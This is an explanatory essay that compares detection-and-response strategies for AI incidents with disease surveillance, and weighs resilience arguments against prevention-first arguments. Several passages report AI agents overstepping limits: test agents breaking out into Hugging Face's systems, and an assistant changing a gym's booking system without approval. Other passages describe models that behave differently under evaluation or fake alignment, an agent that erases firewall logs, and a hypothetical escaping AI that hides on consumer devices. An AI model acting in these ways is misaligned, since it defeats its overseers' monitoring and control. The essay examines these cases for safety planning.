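# Detection and rapid response as a strategy for AI incidents

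## What a detection-first strategy is and how its performance is measured

A detection-first strategy is an approach to safety that relies mainly on noticing harm early and responding fast, rather than on preventing it. Fire brigades and card-fraud teams work this way, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to need the same skills. In October 2026 the US agencies responsible for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is for organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and little human supervision. It sorts ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

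Prevention keeps a harmful event from starting. Detection is noticing that it has started, response is the action that limits it, and recovery is the return to safe operation. For example, a drinking water utility prevents disease by treating the supply with chlorine. Detection happens when a test finds bacteria or doctors report a cluster of stomach illness. According to FEMA's guidance for emergency planners, the response may be a change of source, a temporary shutdown or a public advisory. Recovery means flushing the pipes, testing again and lifting the advisory.

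Suppose a company is testing an AI agent. The company prevents trouble by blocking every network address except those on an approved list, and detects it with a monitor that flags connections to any other address. Staff respond by terminating the agent and cancelling any passwords it has obtained. They recover by closing the gap and checking the containment before anyone restarts the agent. A fast response depends on work finished before the alarm, such as building the shutdown mechanism, which NIST, NSA and CISA put under "prepare" rather than "respond".

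Containment means stopping a harm from spreading, whether or not anyone can repair the damage already done. For example, a company can contain a data theft within an hour and still never recover the stolen data.

### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or nearly does. Some definitions exclude near misses. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act also defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. By contrast, California's SB 53, a law for developers of the most advanced models, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even when nobody has been harmed, provided the deception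 shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The US agencies use a definition built for loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Their "control incident" must involve significant actions that nobody instructed the system to take, which excludes a criminal's use of a model that follows instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes such cases, covering misuse, malfunction and attacks on AI systems. These differences matter particularly to a detection-first strategy because it relies on near misses as early warnings. A record of completed harms alone would omit near misses and include only cases where the warning came too late.

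Incidents also differ greatly in speed and size. Some consist of small harms that accumulate slowly. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count the conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A public incident database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases at once, so the estimate for that year ranged from about 10,000 to about 110,000 cases. There was no single moment when an alarm should have gone off. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the epidemiological term "endemic" for a harm that persists at a high level. One of their two test cases is fraud with deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people.

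Misuse of a model can move faster. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack with stolen passwords. Sometimes the intruder is an AI agent. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

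### How biosurveillance works

Biosurveillance is the collection and analysis of health, animal and environmental data to find outbreaks or biological attacks early. In the United States, it is based on case reports. Doctors and laboratories must by law report certain diseases to the local or state health department, which passes the reports on to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This passive surveillance is inexpensive, but FEMA warns that the reports may be incomplete and late. Health departments can also phone hospitals to ask about cases, which gets better information but costs more.

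Unlike case reporting, which depends on a diagnosis, syndromic surveillance looks for unusual rises in symptoms or health-seeking behaviour before a diagnosis is confirmed. Its data include complaints at emergency departments, sales of medicines and absences from school. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, a 2004 guide by a CDC working group (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues), notes that this method cannot be expected to detect a single case or a small outbreak, because the first symptoms of diseases that terrorists might spread are common ones.

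Other systems sample the environment. BioWatch, a federal programme, draws air through filters in more than 30 US jurisdictions, and laboratories test the filters for selected pathogens. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC set up a national network to test wastewater for the virus, which infected people shed whether or not they see a doctor. Animals can also give warning. In 1999, epidemiologists were investigating brain inflammation in several elderly people while veterinary pathologists were investigating dead birds in the same area, and together they identified West Nile virus as the cause of both. Other systems, including HealthMap and the World Health Organization's EIOS, scan news and other online reports.

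Software does much of the first sorting, but an epidemiologist in a health department usually decides which signals to investigate. Environmental alarms in particular often lead only to an investigation. According to FEMA, officials want to be very sure before responding because attacks are extremely rare and a response is costly and disruptive.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and delay

Four measures describe how well any such system works, whether it is a monitor on an AI agent or a clinic. Let A be the real events the system flags, B the harmless cases it flags, C the real events it misses, and D the harmless cases it doesn't flag.

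- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags, A/(A+C).
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, B/(B+D).
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real events, A/(A+B).
- Latency is the time from the start of an event to effective action.

A monitor can have high sensitivity and a low false positive rate but still have a low predictive value, meaning that few of its alarms are real. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions, ten of which contain a real incident, and its monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags nine of the ten incidents, along with about 1,000 harmless sessions. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real because incidents are so rare. Buehler and colleagues reached the same conclusion about bioterrorism, finding that the predictive value of an alarm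 will stay near zero as long as attacks remain extremely unlikely. Lowering the threshold for an alarm catches more incidents but makes the average alarm less likely to be real. Only better data or a better method can improve either sensitivity or predictive value without worsening the other.

A system's detection rate also depends on whether outbreaks or days of outbreak are counted. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* distinguishes the probability of detecting an outbreak at all from the probability of an alarm on each day of it. A system can score well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

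Sensitivity is the hardest of the four to measure, because C consists of events that the system did not detect. CDC's evaluation guidelines call for finding these events through a separate source of data, such as medical records. Developers of AI monitors seldom have such a source. Abraham and colleagues chose self-driving cars to check the accuracy of a news-based incident database, because California requires companies that test the cars to report collisions.

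### The chain from onset to containment

Latency is the sum of separate delays. Buehler and colleagues list ten milestones between a person's exposure to a disease and the start of a public health intervention, and the automated alert is only the eighth. A shorter list of milestones applies to both outbreaks and AI incidents.

| Stage | Outbreak | AI agent incident |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first person falls ill | The agent makes its first unauthorised connection |
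| Detection | A clinic records the case | A monitor or a person flags the connection |
| Recognition | An epidemiologist concludes that this is an outbreak | An engineer concludes that the agent has left its task |
| Notification | The report reaches the health authority | The report reaches someone with the power to stop the agent |
| Decision | Officials choose countermeasures | Managers decide to end the test |
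| Action | Teams treat, vaccinate or isolate people | Staff terminate the agent and cancel its passwords |
| Containment | The disease stops spreading | No copy of the agent and no stolen password is still in use |

Public health's standard for this chain is the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within 7 days, notify the authorities within 1 day, and complete the first response actions within 7 more days. Global Health NOW (2026) lists the World Health Organization and the World Bank among the target's adopters.

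Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied the target to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Detection was on time for 54% of the events, notification for 71% and completion of the early response for 49%. Only 27% met all three targets. That share could be no higher than the 49% for the worst stage, and it was much lower because different events failed at different stages. Responders took some action within a day of notification in 80% of the events, but the median time to complete all seven early actions was eight days. The countries chose the events themselves, so the percentages should not be read as rates for outbreaks in general. Missed targets also appear in a larger sample. Resolve to Save Lives' *How 7‑1‑7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries*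 (2026) reports on studies of 1,680 outbreaks, in which no health system met the target every time.

The slowest stage largely determines the total response time. If managers need three days to decide on a shutdown, a monitor that spots the trouble in one minute instead of one hour barely shortens the response. How much harm a delay adds depends on the doubling time, which is the time a growing harm takes to double. A harm that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in the 15 days that 7-1-7 allows from start to finish. California's SB 53 allows a developer 15 days just to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

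### Why compare AI incidents with outbreaks

Disease surveillance is the closest thing to a long trial of the detection-first strategy. Outbreaks are rare, can grow fast, and look ordinary at first. Health agencies have spent decades building systems to catch them and auditing the results, including the failures. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* describes how health services in West Africa misdiagnosed Ebola for months in the epidemic that began in 2013, and were slow to coordinate even after identifying it. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. AI has no comparable record, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

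Data on AI incidents and disease outbreaks have similar faults. Mengesha and colleagues observe that AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size, and that reports of harm are patchy. Reports also come late. In the database that Abraham and colleagues used, the mean delay for self-driving-car incidents was 170 days. In the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, AI policy researcher Akash Wasil instead bases the comparison on the government's task, arguing that both fields require rapid detection of urgent and uncertain threats, with plans and drills prepared in advance. Wasil concedes that scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand advanced AI, and that AI threats are more varied.

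Software leaves logs, so an operator may be able to see an agent's first wrong step, whereas a doctor has to wait for symptoms. But logs don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers also have no logs for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

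A company can correct every copy of a model that it hosts at once, without having to persuade people individually as a vaccination campaign does, but a fault spreads just as easily.

The third difference, which favours the attacker, is that an AI system or its user may adapt to being watched. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone set AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine it until it escaped detection. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. A virus can evolve, but it does not study the surveillance system. Sensitivity measured against last year's AI models may not hold for this year's. The disease record is therefore a better guide to human problems, such as doubt about an alarm or delay over a decision, than to how quickly one machine can detect another.

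There are three positions on how far safety can rely on detection and response. The first is that monitoring and fast response can provide most of the safety needed. The second is that prevention has to come first, because some harms will happen too fast for any response. The third, reflected in the agencies' guidance, is that detection is one of several layers of protection to prepare. The positions differ on five questions: whether anyone sees the event, how many of the alarms are false, whether the response comes in time, whether institutions act on the warning, and whether the harm can be undone.

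## The case that monitoring and response can carry safety

The case for relying on monitoring and response comes mainly from researchers who argue for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the broadest version in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. They want resilience to be the main approach to catastrophic risks, and they reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain powerful AI. AI policy researcher Helen Toner defends a narrower version, covering only deliberate misuse, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

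### Where resilience acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps that lead to harm. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Efforts to make advanced AI safe mostly act on the first two steps, by changing what companies build and who can use it. Adaptation applies once a capability has spread, and acts on the last three steps by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage that follows.

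| Threat | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff | Make staff contact details harder to find | Train staff to spot such emails, and let few people open sensitive files | Plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful |
| Terrorists use AI to attack a power grid | Agree internationally on prosecution, and detect intrusions early | Use AI to find and repair weaknesses | Give hospitals backup power, and rehearse restarting the grid |
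| Institutions let AI systems make major decisions without effective oversight | Limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems prove trustworthy | Require human approval and audits | Remove harmful systems from their roles, and share incident reports |

Monitoring and response make up most of the last column and parts of the others. The remaining measures prevent harm at the target of an attack or in the institution that uses the AI, rather than inside the model. A detection-first strategy therefore adopts only part of what these researchers recommend, so their argument doesn't fully support it.

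### Nobody can list every failure in advance

A developer can block only the failures it has thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of failures that testing missed. "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved wildly in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected users to have. The health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

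Misuse is even harder to list. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether a marketer or a fraudster sends it. Each step of an attack may look innocent, and only the attacker's software combines the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences must be placed where the attack arrives, for example in email filters and browsers, and must work against failures nobody predicted.

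This reasoning assumes that someone will notice an unforeseen failure, and that the first such failure will be mild enough to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the second assumption by pointing to how organisations adopt technology. They argue that if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

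That defence is weaker if an AI system behaves well only while someone is testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it. But the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may already change their behaviour during evaluations. The sepsis tool is also evidence against the argument as well as for it, because it was a detection system that missed too many cases and raised too many false alarms.

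### Restrictions buy months

Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models, which need ever more computing power, and keeping a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the US power grid, out of the wrong hands. Controlling a fixed ability gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that.

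Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch only enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcement would become both more invasive and less effective.

Restrictions also impede legitimate uses while they last. Limiting what a model knows about virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but Bernardi and colleagues point out that it would also hinder students and scientists. Kapoor and Narayanan give a historical example in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

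Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, and proposes preparing for a dangerous ability before it becomes widely available. The time for this, which she calls an adaptation buffer, starts when experts can clearly foresee the ability and ends when attackers can get it. During that time, governments and companies could help power and water suppliers rework their security, build defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

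How long the buffer lasts depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a longer gap of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which account for much of the worry about misuse.

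Gaps of three to seven months support Toner's case against permanent restriction, but they leave defenders little time to replace a hospital's old software, let alone protect a country's power grid. Defenders may have somewhat longer in practice, because companies can test private models and warn them before any public release. Raschka notes that private models may have reached these scores earlier.

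Speed is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take a long time to change their habits, but they accept that an attacker can skip that process. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which they consider under-defended, still have to go through it. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

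### Software can be logged and corrected

The case also rests on the logs that software leaves. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that companies give agents identifiers, log their activity and monitor them in real time. Other software can then search these logs faster than people could. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to help detect the July 2026 intrusion.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend logging, and want operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. But they doubt that logs will be easy to use. Long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive records, and the tools an agent uses may act outside the monitored system. Agents may also work faster than people can follow.

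Even a complete log can be misleading. The agencies describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alarm goes off, because the log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work. In another example, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies therefore advise making sure that agents cannot write to the logs.

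Logging helps only if the agent can't alter the record and someone can tell entries that show harmful activity from those that don't. It also depends on who runs the model, because as open-weight models improve, more dangerous use will happen where the developer has no logs. Defenders then have to detect the attack at its target, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and lose the chance to see it being prepared.

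Software has another advantage, which is that a fix found once can protect every user. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of early internet worms, which spread from computer to computer and did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and distributing repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained from these tools because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. They admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

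The precedent depends on the repair reaching users before an attacker exploits the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Publishing a fix can thus show attackers where the flaw is before users receive the update.

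The advantage also does not extend to open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. And a repair does not undo the harm from attacks that have already happened.

### Small incidents as practice

Resilience also depends on learning. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar learning for AI, with early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report harmful events. Bernardi and colleagues describe this learning as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked.

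In an August 2026 case, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system, without approval, so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The case involved very little harm, but the same fault in a hospital's admissions system could leave someone without a bed. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), Australia's cyber agency used the case to remind organisations that agents may take shortcuts their users never approved.

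An organisation can learn from a small incident only if it detects the incident and identifies the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the best-known AI incident database relies on news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. They also contrast transport with social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

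Small incidents can prepare responders for a large one only if the large one also resembles them and leaves time to apply their lessons. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even briefly. Practice on reversible mistakes does less to prepare responders for such harms.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

Governments have already turned some of these ideas into advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, offers guidance for organisations that build, sell or use AI agents. It concludes, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

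The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain how to do this:

- An agent should stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain.
- If an agent behaves unexpectedly, the system should automatically reduce its permissions.
- Operators should be able to return an agent to an earlier version that worked properly.
- They should separate agents from one another, so that one failure does not spread.
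- They should test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent before they need them.

Automatic limits matter because a person may notice an incident too late. In December 2026, CISA, one of the six agencies, called for faster containment of intrusions that use AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

Yet the same agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also want a person to approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. These rules are preventive, and the rest of the advice depends on them. Rolling back an agent doesn't recover a record it deleted unless someone kept a copy. Failures stay reversible largely because the rules keep agents away from tasks where they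 could do permanent damage. The guidance therefore supports relying on detection and response where mistakes do little harm, but gives little support for doing so elsewhere.

### How much prevention the holders still want

All of these researchers still see a need for prevention. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to controls on AI capabilities. They want companies to test models for dangerous abilities before deployment and to release them in stages, which gives society more time to adapt.

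Toner wants companies to keep their most advanced models private at first, with openly available equivalents following months or years later. She also sees a role for safeguards in models, protection against theft and controls on advanced chips. She opposes trying to keep a given capability out of circulation indefinitely. She warns that adaptation may not be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

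Narayanan and Kapoor go furthest in favor of relying on monitoring and response, but they still support strict regulation of AI in high-consequence uses, training models to refuse harmful requests, and limits on dangerous biological materials. They recommend promoting open-weight models only "cautiously" and being ready to change course. By 2026 they accepted that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time. They also acknowledged that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many government agencies, and they consider the US federal government poor at this kind of work.

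The researchers differ most over loss of control. Toner excludes it from her argument because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues include a gradual form, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI, but they offer their remedies as illustrations, without claiming they would work. Only Narayanan and Kapoor argue that downstream defences can be the primary protection against an AI system that acts against its developer's intentions. They consider a catastrophe caused by such a system speculative and expect untrustworthy behaviour to show up while the stakes are still low.

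## The case that prevention has to come first

People who put prevention first doubt that anyone can count on an untrustworthy AI system revealing itself while the stakes are still low, as supporters of resilience expect. They argue that some harms cannot be undone, that a capable AI system may gain money, computers or access before anyone notices, and that it may learn to avoid its monitors. Any of these claims could be true without the others. An AI system that hid perfectly but did only repairable damage would be a minor problem, and people would have time to act against an irreversible harm that built up visibly over decades.

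### Some harms leave no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case for prevention in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before today's AI. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Societies learned to handle car accidents and epidemics through what he calls the reactive approach, which is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, but this cannot work for a disaster that nobody recovers from.

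Containing 99% of dangerous incidents is an excellent record if people can repair the damage from the other 1%. But if a single failure is irreversible, the chance of surviving 100 independent incidents is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

The same arithmetic applies to prevention, since a safeguard that stops 99% of dangerous events also fails eventually. The irreversibility of harm therefore affects how reliable protection has to be overall, but it doesn't prove that prevention is more reliable than response. Prevention does have the advantage of coming earlier, because if it fails, responders can still try to contain the harm. If the response fails too, no further protection remains.

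In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom extends the argument to disasters short of extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's population. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed the materials from circulation, and a tiny fraction of people would have used the bomb. A good emergency response in one destroyed city would not have protected the next. Bostrom leaves open whether any future invention will be this dangerous, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none will.

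Bostrom argues that a government that waits until a danger is visible before taking drastic measures could have only hours or days to act, whereas building a surveillance system takes years and negotiating a treaty can take decades. The time to act could even run out before the danger is widely recognized, if people deny it or if officials can't explain it without teaching others how to cause it.

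Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the argument to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe that a superintelligence, an AI more capable than all humans, would kill everyone if companies built one with anything like current knowledge. A passage from the book's online supplement, reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divides the work into "Before" and "After". Before, the AI is too weak to kill its makers or resist correction, so engineers can test it, fail and try again. After, it can do both, and it has to keep pursuing the goals its makers intended (stay "aligned") in conditions where nobody could safely test it.

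*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares a failure with superintelligence to the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe launched in 1992. Its controllers lost contact three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked during the 11-month flight and that the fuel lines exploded when the engine restarted. Nobody could reach the probe to replace the valve. Engineers could still apply the lesson to the next probe, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that would be impossible after a failure with superintelligence.

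Some critics object to building policy on such cases. In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and warns that extreme cases make bad law. Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

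Prevention can also have serious drawbacks. Bostrom's most extreme example is a world in which everyone wears a camera and microphone, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when someone appears to be preparing mass destruction. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He also recognises that it could help a despotic government stay in power, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. Such a system would prevent disasters by detecting preparations for them, so it would still depend on how reliably it caught real plots and how often it raised false alarms. In his example, after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

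### Control of resources may come before detection

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. For example, if an agent has already copied itself to rented computers, terminating the original leaves the copies running. Detection currently depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

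Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic losses of control into two tiers. In the first, people can regain control, but only at extreme cost. They have to contain the system, remove the threat and recover from the damage. In the second, they cannot regain control at all, so a response plan is useless and only prevention can help.

How early an incident is detected can determine which tier it falls into. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a highly capable system escapes when it still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Once it has spread, responders may have to shut down whole networks or even the power supply. That could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so leaders would need to be extremely confident that the threat was real before acting. Gruetzemacher doubts that they could reach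 that confidence quickly.

Containment may also not last. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices, along with a program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs that governments are lifting restrictions, it reassembles the system. The system would need to plan long-term and be highly skilled at hacking or persuasion.

The boundary between the tiers can move, however. Gruetzemacher recommends blocking a system's routes to power in advance, for example by giving people physical switches for energy infrastructure and requiring cryptographic authorisation in the hardware of autonomous machines. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not break. He considers this approach more politically achievable than a pause in AI development. His proposals support the claim that the decisive work must come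 before an incident, but much of that work would be on infrastructure rather than on the AI.

A company can also prevent outsiders from misusing a dangerous model by not releasing it. But the model could still gain access to the company's own systems, so preventing that harm has to begin during training or earlier.

### The system may adapt to the monitor

The biologist Kevin Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that "nature is not trying to kill us." A natural pandemic exploits a weakness in human defences only by accident, whereas an attacker can look for one. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt therefore rejects tests for particular genetic sequences as the main method of detection. These tests are the most sensitive kind, he explains, but an attacker who learns which sequences they target can design a pathogen to evade them.

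The AI agent being monitored could itself be the adversary, because it may learn about the monitoring from its training data or come across the monitor while working. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and Gruetzemacher cites experiments in which models schemed, pretended to be aligned or resisted shutdown. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

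A lack of alarms is less reassuring when dangerous models can adapt to monitoring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a year of monitoring would expose 95% of dangerous models that do not hide. If the monitor never raises false alarms, a year without alarms reduces the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.6%. Now suppose that half of dangerous models would recognise the monitor and behave well throughout. A year without alarms would then reduce the chance only to about 5.5%. More years of the same monitoring would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from models that behave well while monitored.

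An AI could also cause visible harm without seeming responsible. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which a superintelligence releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers. People turn to the AI for cures and give it more power. Doctors would easily detect the disease but would find it much harder to identify the cause. The story is an illustration rather than a forecast.

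Attackers can adapt to evade detection only up to a point, because some things are difficult to hide. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in wastewater and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. An attacker can change a pathogen's sequence, but the pathogen still has to multiply to cause a pandemic. The closest equivalent for AI may be monitoring what a system needs to operate, such as computing power, network connections and electricity. This would work best against a system that was expanding fast, since an agent that misused the access it already had might leave no unusual trace.

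### Why Esvelt puts delay before detection

Esvelt values detection highly. He estimates that the United States could sequence wastewater at all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide network at airports could cost only tens of millions. Yet detection comes second in his strategy:

- **Delay** keeps the knowledge and materials needed to cause a pandemic from spreading. Esvelt proposes a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, insurance against catastrophic research accidents and misuse, and screening of all orders for synthetic DNA.
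- **Detect** means finding any spreading pathogen early, including one that nobody has seen before.
- **Defend** means preventing infection, mainly with better protective equipment for essential workers and germicidal lights in buildings.

Delay comes first because the defences aren't ready. When Esvelt wrote, the G7 and the United States had published plans to have a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of people in the United States and as many as half in Europe in the 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced it. An attacker who released a virus at several airports would give responders even less time.

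*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), by Gopal, Bradshaw, Esvelt and colleagues, describes two kinds of pandemic that would defeat current defences. It defines a "wildfire" pathogen as one that kills more than 20% of patients and spreads from each infected person to more than 5.5 others when nobody is immune. A "stealth" pathogen spreads with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later, like a fast-spreading HIV.

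| | Wildfire pandemic | Stealth pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| What people notice | Severe illness and death from the start | Little or nothing until years after infection |
| Why ordinary detection fails | The warning comes, but the disease outruns vaccines | Clinics have no reason to look for a new disease |
| How society breaks down | Workers who supply food, water and power die or stay at home | Most people are already infected when the harm appears |
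| What must be ready | Protective equipment that workers trust | Sequencing that doesn't wait for symptoms, and experts whom people believe |

In a wildfire pandemic, fear alone could keep enough essential workers at home to cause collapse, even if few of them were at real risk of infection. Even if sequencing detected a stealth pandemic early, governments would have to impose costly measures while nobody was in hospital.

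Responses to AI incidents could fail in similar ways. A fast, obvious attack by many agents would resemble a wildfire pandemic, since everyone would see it but responders might not keep up. An AI that worked well for years while gaining access would resemble a stealth pandemic. Faster shutdown would help against the attack, but it would do nothing about the hidden system until someone recognised the threat. Better detection would help expose the hidden system but would do nothing to stop an attack that everyone could already see.

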